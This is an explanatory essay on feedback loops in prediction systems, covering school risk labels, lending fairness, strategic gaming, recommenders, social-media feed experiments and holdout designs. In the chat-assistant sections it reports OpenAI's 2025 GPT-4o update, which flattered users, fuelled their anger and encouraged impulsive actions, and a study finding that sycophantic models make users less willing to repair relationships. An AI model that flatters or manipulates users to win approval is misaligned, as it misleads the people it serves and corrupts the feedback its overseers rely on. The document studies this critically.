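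To find out whether the labels helped, the study used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. A pupil was labelled high-risk if her estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of about three points, was below 78.5%. Pupils within a point of that line were very similar, but only those below it got the label, so the label would probably have caused any gap in their graduation rates.

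| Change of label | Pupils compared | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be substantial, about equal to the gap between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. But the data are compatible with no effect or a small decrease. The result applies only to pupils near the cut-offs, and it measures the effect of the label, regardless of what help the school then gave. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. A weak effect could therefore mean that the help didn't work or that many pupils never got any.

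Pupils did better than predicted, but successful prevention can't explain most of the difference. Among pupils who actually graduated 80% of the time, the system gave white pupils a score of around 35% and non-white pupils one closer to 60%. Those scores were about 45 and 20 points too low, more than an effect of about five points could produce. Because white pupils got lower scores, a school working down the ranking would help them before non-white pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

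The missing record of interventions also affects the next model. The department retrained the model every year on the five most recent groups of pupils whose outcomes it knew. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on pupils from 2011–12 to 2015–16, and the system had already scored three of those five groups. Any help those pupils got would have lowered the new model's risk estimates for similar pupils, and nobody could have corrected for this without knowing who had been helped.

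A label may also discourage the person who gets it. Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil, told The Markup (2023) that by listing children as high risk "you're already labeling them". The study found no sign that labels lowered graduation rates, but it couldn't rule out a drop of up to two percentage points.

Perdomo and colleagues conclude that Wisconsin may not need individual scores. Its schools are so segregated that the state could identify pupils who need help about as effectively from school and district data, and five schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup that this approach would be "much more actionable", because the state could send money and training to whole schools. The argument rests on the assumption that help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate, and the researchers warn against applying it to places with a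 different social geography.

### Predicting use when the aim is to meet need

An institution can also do harm with an accurate prediction of the wrong thing. Lee, Li and colleagues (2026, *Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India*) trained one model on survey data from 55,698 people aged 45 and over, and a second only on those who reported no unmet need for care. The first model predicted 137,488 outpatient visits for the whole sample, almost exactly the 137,301 that people had made. The second predicted about 9% more. The difference in predicted hospital admissions was 28% among poorer people and about 1% among the better off.

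The first model was accurate because it reproduced a pattern in which poor people often go without care. If a health ministry used it to place clinics, poor districts would get fewer, their residents would still make few visits, and the next survey would match the forecast. This loop is hypothetical, because no ministry has used these models. The 28% is also an uncertain measure of unmet need, because the two groups used for training differed in other ways.

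In *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a review of 108 studies, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) expect a similar problem in preventive care that relies on fitness trackers and health apps. Older, poorer and rural people use these tools less, so models have less data about them and are more likely to miss their risks.

### Fair lending rules and later credit scores

A lender that notices a gap between groups may adopt a fairness rule to protect the group with lower scores. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that the rule can end up lowering that group's scores further. In their model, each applicant has a probability ρ of repaying. A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by c₊, and a default changes it by a negative amount c₋, so the expected change is

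Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

The bank's expected profit has the same form, with its own gain and loss. Suppose that repayment earns the bank 1 unit and adds 50 points to the borrower's score, while default costs the bank 4 units and takes away 100 points. The bank breaks even on applicants who repay 80% of the time, and the average score stays the same for applicants who repay about 67% of the time. Between those two rates, loans raise scores on average but lose the bank money. Below 67%, they also lower scores on average.

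Now take a disadvantaged group of 100 applicants. Twenty of them have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. A larger group has 500 applicants, of whom 450 have a 90% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. The bank maximises its profit under each of three rules:

| Rule | Loans to disadvantaged group | Loans to larger group | Average score change, disadvantaged group |
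|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 20 | 450 | +7 |
| Equal approval rates | 90 | 450 | −5.25 |
| Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 50 | about 316 | +10.75 |

Under equal approval rates, the bank makes 40 bad loans in the small group rather than give up hundreds of good ones in the large group. Many of those 40 borrowers default, and the group's average score falls. The third rule, often called equality of opportunity, does better for the disadvantaged group in this example, but the bank complies partly by refusing about 134 reliable applicants in the larger group. The ranking could change with other numbers. Liu and colleagues prove that either fairness rule can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. They also show that if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, fairness rules lower that group's average score in fewer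 cases.

The model leaves out some of the case for lending more. It assumes that a refusal has no effect on an applicant's score, and it doesn't account for what people do with the money. A loan may help a borrower keep her car and her job even if she later defaults. The model also requires the bank to know how loans change scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a method that instead needs only observations of the later effects.

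Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo's *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) finds that a fairer lending policy can cost the lender less in the long run if lending to disadvantaged applicants on whom it expects to break even makes them better customers than refusing them would. But a lender that judges itself by the accuracy of its predictions can also gain when people become worse off. If a default reduces a borrower's chance of repaying the next loan from 50% to 5%, the lender can refuse her next time with little risk of a mistake. The same incentive could lead a school to push its dropout rate towards an extreme.

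### Applicants who aim for the cut-off

People who are scored can also change the things about themselves that the institution measures. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt and three co-authors, treats this as a game in which the institution announces a rule and people then decide how much effort or money to put into meeting it.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of 600 or more, because people with a score of 600 repay often enough to be worth lending to. Approval is worth €300 to each applicant. Applicants can raise their scores for €5 a point, for example by moving debts between accounts, without becoming more likely to repay. They would pay for up to 60 points, so everyone who starts at 540 or above gets a loan. In the lender's next data, many borrowers have a score of exactly 600, and they default more often than people with that score used to.

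The lender can restore its accuracy by raising the cut-off to 660. Applicants who start below 600 now find it too expensive to raise their scores that far. But someone who scores 600 without gaming has to spend €300 to get the loan, and someone who scores 640 has to spend €100, so creditworthy applicants bear the cost of other people's gaming.

Raising a score also costs some applicants more than others. If poorer applicants pay €10 a point, perhaps because they need to buy advice that others get from friends, they can afford only 30 points. At a cut-off of 660, reliable poorer applicants who start with scores from 600 to 629 get no loan. Lowering the cut-off to 630 would admit them, but also richer applicants who start at 570 or above and are bad risks, so no single cut-off treats both groups correctly. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), by Smitha Milli and co-authors,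 shows more generally that protecting an institution's accuracy in this way raises costs for qualified people, and that disadvantaged groups can bear more of those costs.

### Gaming and real improvement

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It describes the lender's problem well, but it doesn't hold for every response to a rule. An applicant who pays off an expensive debt may raise her score and also become more likely to repay. Her new score is as informative as the old one, and both she and the lender are better off.

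When people change something a model measures, they may change the outcome it predicts or only the measurement. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success. Children in homes with many books may succeed because their parents read to them, in which case buying books that nobody reads won't help. But the purchase could be a real improvement if the child reads them. A model trained only to predict can't distinguish these cases, because the number of books was a good predictor either way.

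An institution that wants applicants to improve has to know which features cause the outcome and give applicants a way to change them. Retraining alone may reduce the weight on a feature that applicants have learned to fake, but they will then look for another one.

### Paying people to change their phone habits

Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested such responses in Kenya, where lenders use mobile phone data to decide on small loans. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), they built a smartphone app that resembled those lenders' apps and recorded how people used their phones. They first paid participants to change particular habits, to estimate how hard each habit was to change. Sending a few more text messages is easier than getting other people to call.

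In one experiment, researchers paid participants according to what a decision rule inferred about them from their phone use, which gave them a reason to influence the result. Some rules came from standard machine learning. Others used estimates of how hard different phone habits were to fake, and relied less on the easy ones. When participants could manipulate their behaviour, these adjusted rules made better decisions than the standard ones, even when the rule was public.

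This is good evidence that people respond to a rule and that a lender can anticipate the response, but weaker evidence about how much manipulation happens in ordinary lending, because participants were invited and paid to respond. A real applicant may want a loan much more than a participant wants a small payment, but she may also have no idea what the lender looks at. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone became better at repaying a loan.

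Lenders often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming, but honest applicants need to know what to improve, and the Kenyan results suggest that secrecy isn't the only defence. However, features that are hard to fake can also be hard to improve. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a score that the Dutch authorities used to flag students for possible misuse of a college grant. The score combined a student's age and distance from her parents, and multiplied the result by 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education and by 1.0 for higher professional education. If the other factors came to 70, the vocational student scored 84, which put her in the "very high risk" category, while the other student scored 70 and stayed below it. A student might fake her distance by registering a false address, but she could lower her score honestly only by moving house,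 changing course or getting older.

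## Recommenders and chat assistants that learn from the users they influence

When someone chooses a video, her choice becomes training data, even though she usually isn't trying to influence anything. People who game a credit score, by contrast, know that a lender is scoring them and want something from the result.

When a user opens a video app, its recommender system estimates how likely she is to watch each of a large pool of videos and shows her the few with the highest estimates. The platform records which one she picks and, at the next retraining, uses that choice as evidence of her taste and the taste of similar users. The new model then ranks similar videos higher. The platform gets no data on whether she would have liked the videos that the old model ranked too low for her to see.

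*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) is named after this process, in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. Pedreschi and colleagues accept that librarians, friends and television advertisements have long shaped people's choices. Recommenders differ in degree because they are on almost every online platform, tailor suggestions to each person, record every response and can retrain with little human oversight.

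### Suggestions that suit each user and hurt the group

Pedreschi and colleagues distinguish effects on individuals from systemic effects, the collective result of everyone's interactions with the system. Variety can increase for each individual while decreasing across the group. Suppose 100 readers each buy two books a year, all different, for a total of 200 titles. A bookshop's recommender then introduces them all to the same three bestsellers, and each reader buys those three and one book that no one else buys. Each reader now buys four titles a year instead of two, but the group buys 103 different titles instead of 200. Pedreschi and colleagues describe this pattern in online shops that recommend what similar customers bought. A customer survey would not reveal the group's loss of variety, because every customer has more variety than before.

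In 2017, the navigation services Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent so many drivers off congested highways and through the narrow, hilly streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents couldn't get out of their driveways. Players in Helbing's road experiments similarly lost points when too many of them switched routes at once.

To follow such a loop over many rounds, researchers would need to know what the recommender showed each person, what that person did next, and when the platform retrained on the result. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that most datasets contain only people's choices. The platforms hold the rest of this information, so researchers have studied repeated retraining mainly in simulations.

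Pedreschi and colleagues also want to spread ownership of recommenders from a few large companies to many smaller firms and society more broadly. That would limit how many people a single bad ranking could reach and give dissatisfied users alternatives. But a small firm that trains its recommender on its own users' clicks creates the same feedback loop as a large one.

### What a click measures

A click depends on what a person likes and on what she saw first. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, model the effect of position by multiplying an item's appeal by

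f(n) = n^(−0.8)

where n is its place in the list. They chose this formula to approximate observed click rates. An item in second place keeps 57% of its pull, and one in tenth place keeps 16%.

That discount can keep the worse of two videos in first place. In a hypothetical example, 10% of visitors would watch video A if it were first, and 12% would watch video B if it were first instead. If the platform happens to put A first, then of 1,000 visitors, 100 watch A and about 69 watch B. A platform that treats clicks as a measure of taste concludes that people prefer A and leaves it on top. If B had started first, 120 would have watched B and 57 would have watched A. Each order produces data that favour it, so retraining changes neither. Both are therefore performatively stable, although only the second puts the better video first.

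B could still overtake A from second place if more than about 17% of visitors wanted to watch it. The loop therefore keeps slightly better rivals from overtaking the current leader, but not much better ones.

Dividing B's 69 clicks by 0.57 recovers the true figure of about 120, much as dividing by patrol share corrected the crime counts. But this requires the size of the position effect, which the platform can't measure from a list that always has the same order.

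### A hundred simulated users

Chaney and colleagues simulated the loop over many rounds with 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items appeared and every user chose one item. Different recommenders ranked items by overall popularity, item attributes, the choices of the user's friends, or patterns in everyone's past choices. For comparison, one recommender ranked items at random and an "ideal" one ranked them by exactly how much each user would enjoy them.

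Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. Two users with ten items each and five in common score 5/15, or one third. People with similar tastes should end up with similar items, so the researchers counted only the similarity beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

With recommenders trained only once, after 50 steps, users became slightly more alike than their tastes justified, then drifted back. With retraining at every step, all the recommenders except the random one made users too similar, and the excess similarity grew each round without making users better off. Ranking by popularity had the strongest effect across the whole population. Users who got less enjoyment from their choices had generally become more like their nearest neighbour, which suggests that people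 with unusual tastes were harmed most.

Users' tastes were fixed in this simulation, so they behaved alike because they saw the same items in the same prominent places, not because the recommendations persuaded them. The simulated users also couldn't get bored of similar items or close the app, so the size of the effect on a real platform could be quite different.

The paper's warning about testing depends less on these assumptions. When a company compares new recommenders using logs gathered under an old one, those that resemble the old one score too well, because users mostly chose from what it showed them. The company can therefore pick the wrong system, like the lender whose records made the model that shut out a whole group of applicants look better.

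### Why a bubble may stop growing

The American activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for the worry that personalised selection would show people only what they already agreed with. In the usual account, a reader clicks on an article that suits her politics, the recommender offers more of the same, her views harden, and she clicks on something stronger. Chaney and colleagues suggest that such bubbles and the sameness in their simulation may both arise because the recommender relies too heavily on what it has already learned about people.

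Trilling (2024), in *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, points out that if the loop amplified users' views without limit, as the usual account implies, most users would soon have become extremists, and they haven't. He gives several reasons why an amplifying loop can level off. Readers get bored with similar material and leave, so many recommenders deliberately mix in other material. The tenth article on a subject also tends to change a reader's mind less than the first, and family, work and other media continue to influence readers.

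These are good reasons to doubt that a loop will grow without limit, but it can still level off at a harmful point. The hypothetical lender's default rate leveled off at twice the recession's direct effect. Trilling mentions the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, both of which researchers have linked to social media dynamics, but argues that we can't tell from such disasters how the loops usually behave. Researchers need experiments on real users to find that out.

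### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics ran several experiments with researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that the median American user got 50% of their content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups and 15% from opposing ones. About one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. But only about 7% of what the median user saw was about politics, which limits the effect any change to the feed could have.

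The researchers then ranked like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of 23,377 participants for three months. Those sources supplied 36% of what this group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party). The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th.

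Participants also clicked on a larger share of the like-minded posts that remained. Under Facebook's ordinary ranking, those clicks would have counted in favour of showing them more such posts.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced participants' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Participants spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. After three months, their political knowledge had not changed significantly, nor had their polarization or other main attitudes.

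Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents in 2021, objected to the trial's timing. In an interview quoted in an article in Stars and Stripes (2023), she said that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups that would fill any feed with problematic content, and that Meta had temporarily introduced some of its strongest protections against extreme posts. The way participants were recruited supports part of her objection. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, they joined through invitations at the top of their existing feeds, so the algorithm had already influenced them before the trial began. Switching it off therefore tests whether that influence goes away, not whether it ever happened.

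### Switching the algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that tested switching between two feeds in both directions. In summer 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers, working without X's cooperation, paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

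Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues than those who stayed. Of those who switched, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Affective polarization and party loyalty didn't change. People who switched the algorithm off showed no significant change in any of these attitudes.

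The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. The algorithmic feed had 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed, and it promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. Users who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. These follows also changed their chronological feed, so switching back would not have restored what they saw before. In that feed, conservative accounts supplied 60% more posts than they did for people who had never switched.

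This is a feedback loop that works through the accounts a user follows. The platform shows a post, the user follows its author, and the author's later posts appear in the feed whether or not the algorithm recommends them. If Facebook users had built up their friends and groups in a similar way, switching off the algorithm in 2020 would have left much of its influence in place.

The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect from the total sample, because the effects of switching on the algorithmic feed come only from the 1,206 participants who began on the chronological feed. They had chosen an unusual setting and may have reacted differently from other users. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

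X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats, Republicans and independents, although it seems to have persuaded mainly the last two groups. This result also doesn't look much like a filter bubble. The resonance effect described in Helbing's manifesto would have strengthened opinions on both sides.

### Removing hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed a much narrower part of the X feed. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which scored political posts on eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, with the first three as a baseline, and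 appeared in *Science* in 2025.

In one arm, 727 people either kept their normal feed or had hostile posts pushed far down, which cut their exposure by 91%. In the other, 529 people either kept their normal feed or saw extra hostile posts, which raised their exposure by 23%. Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated the party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did.

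Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. That comparison makes a small shift sound more lasting than the data can show, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended and nobody knows whether the changes lasted a month. The confidence intervals also nearly reach zero.

The interventions didn't significantly change how often people visited X, or how often they liked or reshared posts. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. A ranking that rewards engagement would therefore favour political posts in general, and might promote hostile ones along with the rest. The experiment gives good evidence that hostile posts affect users' feelings, but weaker evidence that users' clicks lead the algorithm to show them more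 hostile posts.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants and duration | Result for political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | About a third less from like-minded sources | 23,377; three months | No measurable effect on eight measures |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Newest posts first | Existing users; three months | No significant effect |
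| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched on | 1,206; about seven weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no change in polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched off | 3,759; about seven weeks | No significant effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 91% fewer hostile posts | 727; seven days of treatment | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 23% more hostile posts | 529; seven days of treatment | 2.5 degrees colder |

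### Three months of a slow loop

Suppose a feed shifts opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a month. If every shift lasts, the total is 0.03 after three months and 0.6 after five years, which would be a large political change. If a fifth of the accumulated shift fades each month, the total is about 0.024 after three months and never exceeds 0.05. Researchers running a three-month trial could hardly distinguish 0.03 from 0.024, so they can't use it to determine whether the feed's long-term effect on public opinion will be large or small.

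Both patterns appeared in the experiments on X. Participants who saw extra hostile posts reported about five points more anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but the effect did not appear in the survey at the end. The new follows remained and kept supplying posts. Changes may therefore accumulate in people's connections rather than their moods, and a trial that measures only attitudes could miss them.

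Nyhan and colleagues say their design can't capture effects that build up over years. They checked whether the results differed by how long people had been on Facebook and found no sign that they did. This is some evidence against a slow feedback loop, although even the newest members had used the platform before the trial.

Randomly assigning individuals to feeds can also miss an algorithm's effect on what people post. Politicians, newspapers and activists write for the algorithm that most people use. If that algorithm rewards angry posts, they may all write angrier ones, which then reach the chronological feeds as well. Comparing the two groups would miss that change, just as alternating patrol maps within one police division hid the effect of shared crime records.

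### Bias passed to a machine and back

Like a recommender, a chat assistant can learn from the people it influences, though it writes its replies instead of choosing from other people's posts. Developers train a language model to produce more of the replies that score well on reward signals, some of which come from users' ratings. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying this kind of training as cultural selection, in which human preferences help determine which machine behaviours survive.

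Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot measured influence in both directions in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a 2024 series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one experiment, people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, although that was correct only half the time. An algorithm trained on their answers labeled groups "more sad" 65% of the time. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers went from answering "more sad" about 50% of the time to about 56%.

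The algorithm enlarged the bias because a model that can't distinguish the right answer makes fewer errors on its training data by giving the more common one. A slight imbalance in people's answers can therefore become a larger one in the model's. People then absorbed part of the enlarged bias. They did not pick up a comparable bias from other people's answers, partly because those answers were less biased. The experiment ended without training another algorithm on the new participants' answers, so it doesn't show whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off.

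There is also evidence that chatbots influence how people speak. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in academic talks on YouTube after the chatbot's release in November 2022. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had drafted. A later version of the study found the same pattern in conversational podcasts, where scripts are a less likely explanation. People may also have picked up the words from each other. Such recordings can become training data for later models, though training on model-written text can make a model's output less varied even if people don't change how they speak.

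### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

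A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can do this. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then favours flattery, even though both replies still have the same scores on each signal.

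The new model's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

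The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on users' approval, as the new training signal did. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will do well on both. The expert testers were useful because they judged the replies by a different standard.

OpenAI withdrew the update before the feedback loop could repeat. A longer release would have produced ratings from people accustomed to flattery, and OpenAI might have trained the next model on those ratings. The company's account gives no figures for how much user ratings contributed to the flattery or how the flattery affected users. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good.

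### Do people reward the flattery that changes them?

In October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

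People in these experiments therefore preferred the replies that made them less likely to apologise. A company that trained on their ratings would get a more flattering model. Its users might then become surer of themselves and rate candid replies even lower in the next round. However, nobody in the study retrained a model, and people who say they are unwilling to apologise after one conversation may change their minds before they next meet the other person.

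## Detecting a loop and reducing its harm

The researchers who tested flattering chatbots could measure the effect because they decided which participants were flattered. An institution already using a system usually has only its own records, in which the system's influence is mixed with the effects of everything else that happened at the time.

A hypothetical group of 40 clinics uses a model to estimate each patient's chance of missing an appointment. When the chance is high, the clinic books a second patient into the same slot. If both turn up, both wait longer, and some patients skip their next visit after a long wait. When the model launches, it rates 10,000 patients as high-risk. These patients had been missing 20% of their appointments, and a year later they miss 29%.

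### Why a good fit proves nothing

The clinics retrain the model on the year's records, and it now correctly predicts 29%. The rise might be due entirely to outside causes, such as a closed bus route, or partly to double-booking. The clinics can't tell which from the records, because they double-booked every high-risk patient and so never observed what these patients would have done otherwise. The school that calculated dropout risk from absences alone had the same problem, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that it is a general problem for fixed prediction rules.

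A model can also fail in use without a feedback loop, even if it passed every test on past data. *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* (Kondor, Hafez and colleagues, 2024) describes how the British exam regulator Ofqual graded students by algorithm in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Ofqual validated its model on earlier year groups and checked it for bias. The model still gave about 40% of students lower grades than they could reasonably have expected, and schools in disadvantaged areas did worst.

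Software that monitors incoming data would detect the clinics' rise from 20% to 29%, but not its cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) proposes a detector for shifts that predictions cause. The detector was tested on three datasets to which the researchers had added the effect, so it still needs to be tested on a deployed system.

### A group outside the system

A holdout group is a set of people or places randomly chosen to stay outside a system's influence, for comparison. For example, the clinics could have picked 1,000 of the 10,000 patients at random on launch day and never double-booked them.

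| Group | Missed before launch | Missed a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 patients in the system | 20% | 29% | +9 points |
| 1,000 patients in the holdout | 20% | 25% | +5 points |

The bus closure affected both groups, so it accounts for 5 points of the rise and the system for the other 4. With these numbers, the margin of error on the system's 4 points is about 3 points either way. With a holdout of 200, the margin would have been about 6 points, too wide to rule out that the system had no effect.

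A holdout can also reveal a loop that doesn't show in the totals. If bus services had improved instead and cut missed appointments by 4 points, the rate would have fallen to 16% in the holdout but stayed at 20% among the other patients. A manager looking only at the 20% would have thought nothing had happened.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes retraining medical risk scores on data from a holdout set, a group of patients who are not given a score. Its main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin helps prevent. Women with high scores get aspirin and fewer of them fall ill, so a model retrained on their records would underestimate the danger. Women in the holdout set would instead get the care that doctors gave before the score existed. Training only on women who had a score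 but got no aspirin wouldn't solve the problem, because those are the women doctors judged to be at low risk.

Without a holdout, a score can settle at a misleading value. In an example from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, a patient has a 50% risk untreated and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. Her score could settle at 30%, because that score leads to partial treatment, which makes her true risk 30%. The score is performatively stable, but she keeps getting less treatment than she needs.

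Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend withholding a useful score from a holdout group on the grounds that this confines the harm of inaccurate predictions to that group, whereas the alternatives make the score inaccurate for everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm from using holdouts grows no faster than N^(2/3) in a population of size N, so a population eight times as large would have at most about four times the harm, or half as much per person. This argument concerns totals, and the women in the holdout are still harmed for the benefit of later patients. It also assumes that the score helps, but in the clinics the holdout patients were better off without it.

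### Staggered starts, lotteries and logs

If the clinics can't all start at once, they can draw lots for the order and compare those already double-booking with those still waiting. Suppose the rate of missed appointments is 1 percentage point higher than in the waiting clinics after three months of double-booking, 2 points higher after six and 4 points higher after twelve. A loop could explain the growing harm, but so could patients who are slow to react. To find out whether retraining makes it worse, half the clinics could keep the original model while the others retrain theirs.

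Staggering the starting dates works only while some clinics are still waiting to start, and only if managers don't choose their own dates, because a clinic that expects trouble might ask to go last. Another option is to switch the whole system on and off in alternate weeks, but then a patient put off by a long wait one week may miss an appointment the next. The alternating patrol maps in Los Angeles had a similar problem.

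The clinics could also use a lottery for individual decisions, for example by double-booking a random half of the patients close to the cut-off. This measures the effect of one more double-booking on people who may already have had several, so it misses most of the accumulated effect. It also doesn't measure the effect on patients far from the cut-off. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that lenders can't currently use this method to learn about interest rates, because regulation stops them from assigning rates at random.

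All these methods need a good log. For each appointment, it should contain the score, the model version, the decision, the probability of that decision and what the staff actually did. A recommender's log should include every item shown, in order, and what people clicked. A missing log can make an experiment much less useful, as in Wisconsin, where nobody had systematically recorded the help that schools gave.

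Sometimes the system has already created the variation an analyst needs. Wisconsin's cut-offs did so, and a curve in the model can as well. Suppose a patient's risk of missing an appointment depends on her distance from the clinic, x, and on the prediction, p:

risk = αx + βp

If the model is a straight line, p = 0.5x, the data determine only the sum α + 0.5β. A sum of 0.6 could mean that α is 0.6 and predictions have no effect, or that α is 0.2 and β is 0.8. If the model is p = 0.5x + x², the true risk also curves if predictions affect it, and the curvature gives β. But this method works only if distance has no curved effect of its own, which can't be checked with these data.

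Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend using such estimates for small changes to a model, since the conclusions become more fragile the more the new model differs from the old one. They also used census data with simulated effects to test what happens when nothing separates the predictions from the features. In that case, adding the old predictions as an input made forecasts for a new model worse.

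### When the comparison group is affected too

The clinics' holdout patients share waiting rooms with the other patients, so double-booking makes them wait longer too. If the longer waits raise their missed appointments by 2 points, the bus closure caused only 3 points of their rise, and the system's effect on its own patients is 6 points rather than 4. This is interference, in which one person's treatment affects another person's outcome.

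Interference can also make a system look better than it is. If receptionists phone high-risk patients to remind them, and no longer have time to phone patients in the holdout group, that group's attendance falls and the calls seem more useful than they are.

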